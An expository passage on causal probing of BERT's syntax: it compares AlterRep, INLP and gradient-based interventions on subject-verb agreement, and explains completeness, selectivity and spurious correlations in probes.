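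This is some reassurance about the 14-point rise, but the range test can miss a lot of abnormal activity. When a planted route kept each neuron within its normal range and only their combination was abnormal, the test caught at most 2.6% of cases. It also covers only the feed-forward neurons at one word, not attention. A clause boundary would plausibly act through attention, since its role is to determine which noun the verb draws on. Applying the test to BERT would therefore require recording normal attention patterns as well.

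### Completeness and selectivity

Even a vector that looks natural may encode the wrong change. The proof that AlterRep flips probes' predictions applies only to the probes that supplied its directions, so an independent check needs other probes. When Canby and colleagues tested subject number in BERT, they trained such validation probes on separate Wikipedia sentences and applied them to the masked verb's vector. The number of a noun between the subject and verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", was supposed to stay unchanged.

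For an intervention that flips a property, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the intended value. If the aim is to make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity is

1 − (change in the probe's probabilities for the other property) / (largest possible change)

Suppose a probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 for the noun between the subject and the verb before the intervention, and 0.6 afterwards. The probability changed by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low.

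The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack use gradients to adjust the vector until a non-linear probe's prediction changes. RLACE, like INLP, erases information.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
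| AutoAttack | Gradient-based flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient-based flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep was clearly the best method here, and also the best in layers 10 and 11. In layers 1 to 9, however, all three gradient-based methods were more reliable at changing grammatical number, and that range includes layers 5 to 8, where the boundary push had its effects.

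How much this matters depends on why AlterRep was less reliable in those layers, but Canby and colleagues discuss only the combined score for those layers. If AlterRep only partly changes the boundary representation, the true effect on agreement is larger than 14 points. If it also changes other properties, some of the 14 points may be unrelated to the boundary.

The ranking may also differ for clause boundaries. Number in the masked verb's vector matters most to agreement in about layers 10 to 12, where AlterRep performed best. A linear method may work best once a model has prepared a property for use, and BERT seems to use the clause boundary earlier than number. If so, AlterRep could be quite reliable for the boundary in layers 5 to 8. This is speculative, but validation probes for the boundary could test it.

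AlterRep's best result came at α = 0.1, compared with α = 4 in the boundary study. Raising α generally made the intervention less selective, so the higher value would be a concern if both studies used the same scale, but they may not have. Under the 2021 definition, α = 0.1 would leave each component at a tenth of its original size, barely past the boundary. It would be surprising if so small a component completely changed an independent probe's predictions.

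One possible reason is that the probes' weights were not scaled to length one. Without that scaling, the push grows with the square of the weights' length, so weights of length 10 would turn α = 0.1 into an effective strength of 10. Canby and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies each probe's score by the whole vector instead of the probe's direction, which is probably a misprint. It is therefore unclear whether their best setting was weaker or stronger than α = 4.

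The validation probes also have limits. In the last layer, they were 99.4% accurate on the subject's number but only 88.4% on the other noun's. They were trained on unaltered vectors, so their predictions for strongly pushed vectors are extrapolations. Even a completeness of 1.00 therefore doesn't guarantee that BERT's own layers process the vector as the probes do.

### What else a probe's direction carries

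AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 means that flipping the subject's number also changed probes' predictions of another noun's number. This may be partly because the two nouns' numbers were correlated in the data. In test sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, that noun was plural about 14% of the time when the subject was singular and 29% when the subject was plural. Canby and colleagues deliberately left this correlation in the sentences used to compute the directions, because real studies can't always remove it.

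Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can pick up a correlated property even when it could classify correctly without it. Their proof applies to probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Ravfogel and colleagues used support-vector machines, which maximise this margin.

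For example, suppose a vector has two entries, one that records the clause boundary perfectly and one that records something else, such as how recently a noun appeared. One probe could use only the clause entry, with weights (1, 0), while another uses both entries equally, with weights of about (0.71, 0.71).

| Word | Clause entry | Other entry | Score, clause entry only | Score, both entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
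| Inside, hard to classify | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Inside, easy | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Outside, hard to classify | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Outside, easy | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both probes classify every word correctly, but training will produce the one that uses both entries because its margin is 1.41 instead of 1. The additional entry only has to help with the hard words, so it can be useful even though it has the wrong sign for both easy words and is not a good guide overall.

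A push along this direction can then go badly wrong. Pushing the easy outside word, (−3, 1), inward with α = 1 gives (−1, 3). The probe now classifies it as inside, but its clause entry is still negative, and a later layer would respond mostly to the change in the other entry. With α = 4 the word becomes (2, 6). The clause entry is now positive, but the other entry is six times as large as in any of the training words. Further rounds of INLP would not separate the two entries, because they add directions without correcting the earlier ones.

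Kumar and colleagues also found the problem in practice. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another without relying on negation words such as "never", so erasing information about negation should not have affected it. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated erasure reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. A researcher could have wrongly concluded from this drop that the classifier relied on negation.

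Canby and colleagues reply that earlier studies had shown such failures only for linear erasure, and had tested whether a model could be retrained to use a property, not whether it already used it. They conclude that the most serious problems generally affect methods that erase a property, and that flipping it is more reliable. This answers only part of the objection. In their results, AlterRep was slightly less selective than INLP, at 0.72 against 0.78, and its higher reliability came entirely from completeness. Kumar and colleagues' proof concerns the probe's direction, which AlterRep takes unchanged from INLP.

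The better defence of the boundary study is its design, which required the inward push to raise errors in sentences with an attractor but not in others. This requirement rules out most properties correlated with the boundary, but changing closeness to the last noun would produce the same pattern. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this problem the Rashomon effect, where changing either of two properties has the same effect on the output, so the intervention can't show which one the model uses.

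Kumar and colleagues offer a way to measure a probe's reliance on a spurious correlation before any push. They take examples in which the correlation fails and compare the probe's accuracy with that of a clean probe, trained on data without the correlation. If a boundary probe got 60% of these examples right and the clean probe got 90%, the boundary probe's spuriousness score would be 1 − 60/90, or 0.33. For the skater study, the relevant examples would be words that directly follow a noun but are outside a relative clause, and words that are inside one but don't directly follow a noun.

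In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) edit the sentence itself rather than its hidden vectors, because researchers often can't ensure that changing a vector alters only the intended property. In Spanish, for example, they replace "programador" with "programadora" and adjust the article and adjectives to match. Probes that predicted a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence were over 90% accurate on ordinary text but only about 60% accurate once the edited sentences were added, which shows how heavily probes can rely on correlations.

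Clause boundaries are harder to change by editing the input. Moving the end of the relative clause in "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy" requires adding or replacing words, and the new words add cues of their own. An ambiguous sentence avoids this problem because the same words can be parsed in two ways.

### Changing the parse by gradient descent

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) uses ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling". The missing verb should be "were" if "the boy and the dog" is a single phrase, but "was" if "and" joins two clauses, "the woman saw the boy" and "the dog was falling".

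They trained structural probes, then changed the sentence's hidden vectors at one layer to fit one of the two structures:

1. Compute the probe's distances between words and measure how far they are from those in the chosen structure.
2. Work out which small change to the vectors would reduce this error fastest, and make it.
3. Repeat until the error has stopped improving for 5,000 steps.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of the candidate words.

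The experiment used 243 sentences of this kind and a version of BERT-large. Changing the vectors to fit the "were" structure made plural verbs significantly more likely in layers 6 to 14, among others. In layers 4 to 21, it raised the probability of plural verbs more than changing the vectors to fit the "was" structure did. These results come from a three-layer non-linear probe. Changes made using a different probe, which estimates how deep each word lies in the sentence's structure, had no consistent effect.

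Changing vectors until a probe gives a new answer resembles an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes fool a classifier without altering anything important. Tucker and colleagues point out that they moved the vectors between two valid readings and looked for changes in the model as well as the probe. A change that only fooled the probe would not be expected to shift BERT's choice of verb in the direction grammar predicts. Comparing the two structures also cancels out general damage, to the extent that both changes cause the same amount.

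The coordination sentences help rule out the main rival explanation of the skater result. Every noun in the example is singular, so BERT could not make "were" more likely by relying more on the nearest noun or by copying a plural mark from another noun. It has to treat two singular nouns as one plural subject. The list of words that fit the plural structure also includes "as" ("saw the boy and the dog as …"), which raises a small doubt. Since "as" has no number, separate figures for "were" and "are" would be better evidence about agreement.

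The two experiments also differ in ways that make a shared error less likely. Ravfogel and colleagues used linear probes trained on template sentences and changed one word's vector. Tucker and colleagues got their clearest results from non-linear probes trained on newspaper text, and changed the vectors of the whole sentence. Shortcuts specific to the templates, such as the absence of "and", could not have produced the coordination result. The studies' similar results make it more likely that BERT uses some record of sentence structure to choose a verb's number. They don't show that AlterRep changed the record of relative clauses in particular, because the coordination sentences contain no relative clauses.

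The layers where the interventions worked match only loosely between the two studies. In BERT-large, the boundary push worked in layers 12 to 17, while the change of structure already had an effect in layer 6. This may be because later layers can undo an early change to one word but not a change to the whole sentence. The two studies also changed different properties, which could account for some of the difference.

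Null results also call for caution because a model may encode the same information more than once. In a follow-up study, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) estimated how much each half of BERT-base's hidden vectors reveals about a word's depth in the sentence. The first 384 entries carried 2.2 units of information and the last 384 carried 2.6, but together they carried only 2.7, so most of the information was present twice. A probe may learn from one copy while the model uses the other, and changing the probe's copy then has no effect on the output.

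To fix this, they hid a random part of each vector while training the probe, so that the probe had to learn from every copy. With 40% of the entries hidden, the coordination effect in BERT-base became larger, and depth probes, which had done little or nothing before, also changed the verb. They also found effects in some models trained for other tasks, where the earlier method had found none.

INLP's repeated rounds partly address the same problem, but eight rounds may still leave some copies of the clause-boundary information in place. If so, the 14-point rise could understate how much BERT relies on the boundary.

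AlterRep and gradient-based intervention have not been compared on the same sentences. Researchers could train a non-linear probe to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one, hiding part of each vector during training. They could then use gradient descent to change the masked verb's representation in the skater sentence until the probe classifies it as inside the clause. Layers 5 to 8 of BERT-base would suit this test because gradient-based methods were more reliable than AlterRep there, at least for number. Researchers could check what each method had changed with validation probes for the boundary, the subject's number and the distance to the last noun. If both methods moved the boundary but only AlterRep made "are" more likely, the 14-point rise would probably come from something else encoded in AlterRep's directions.
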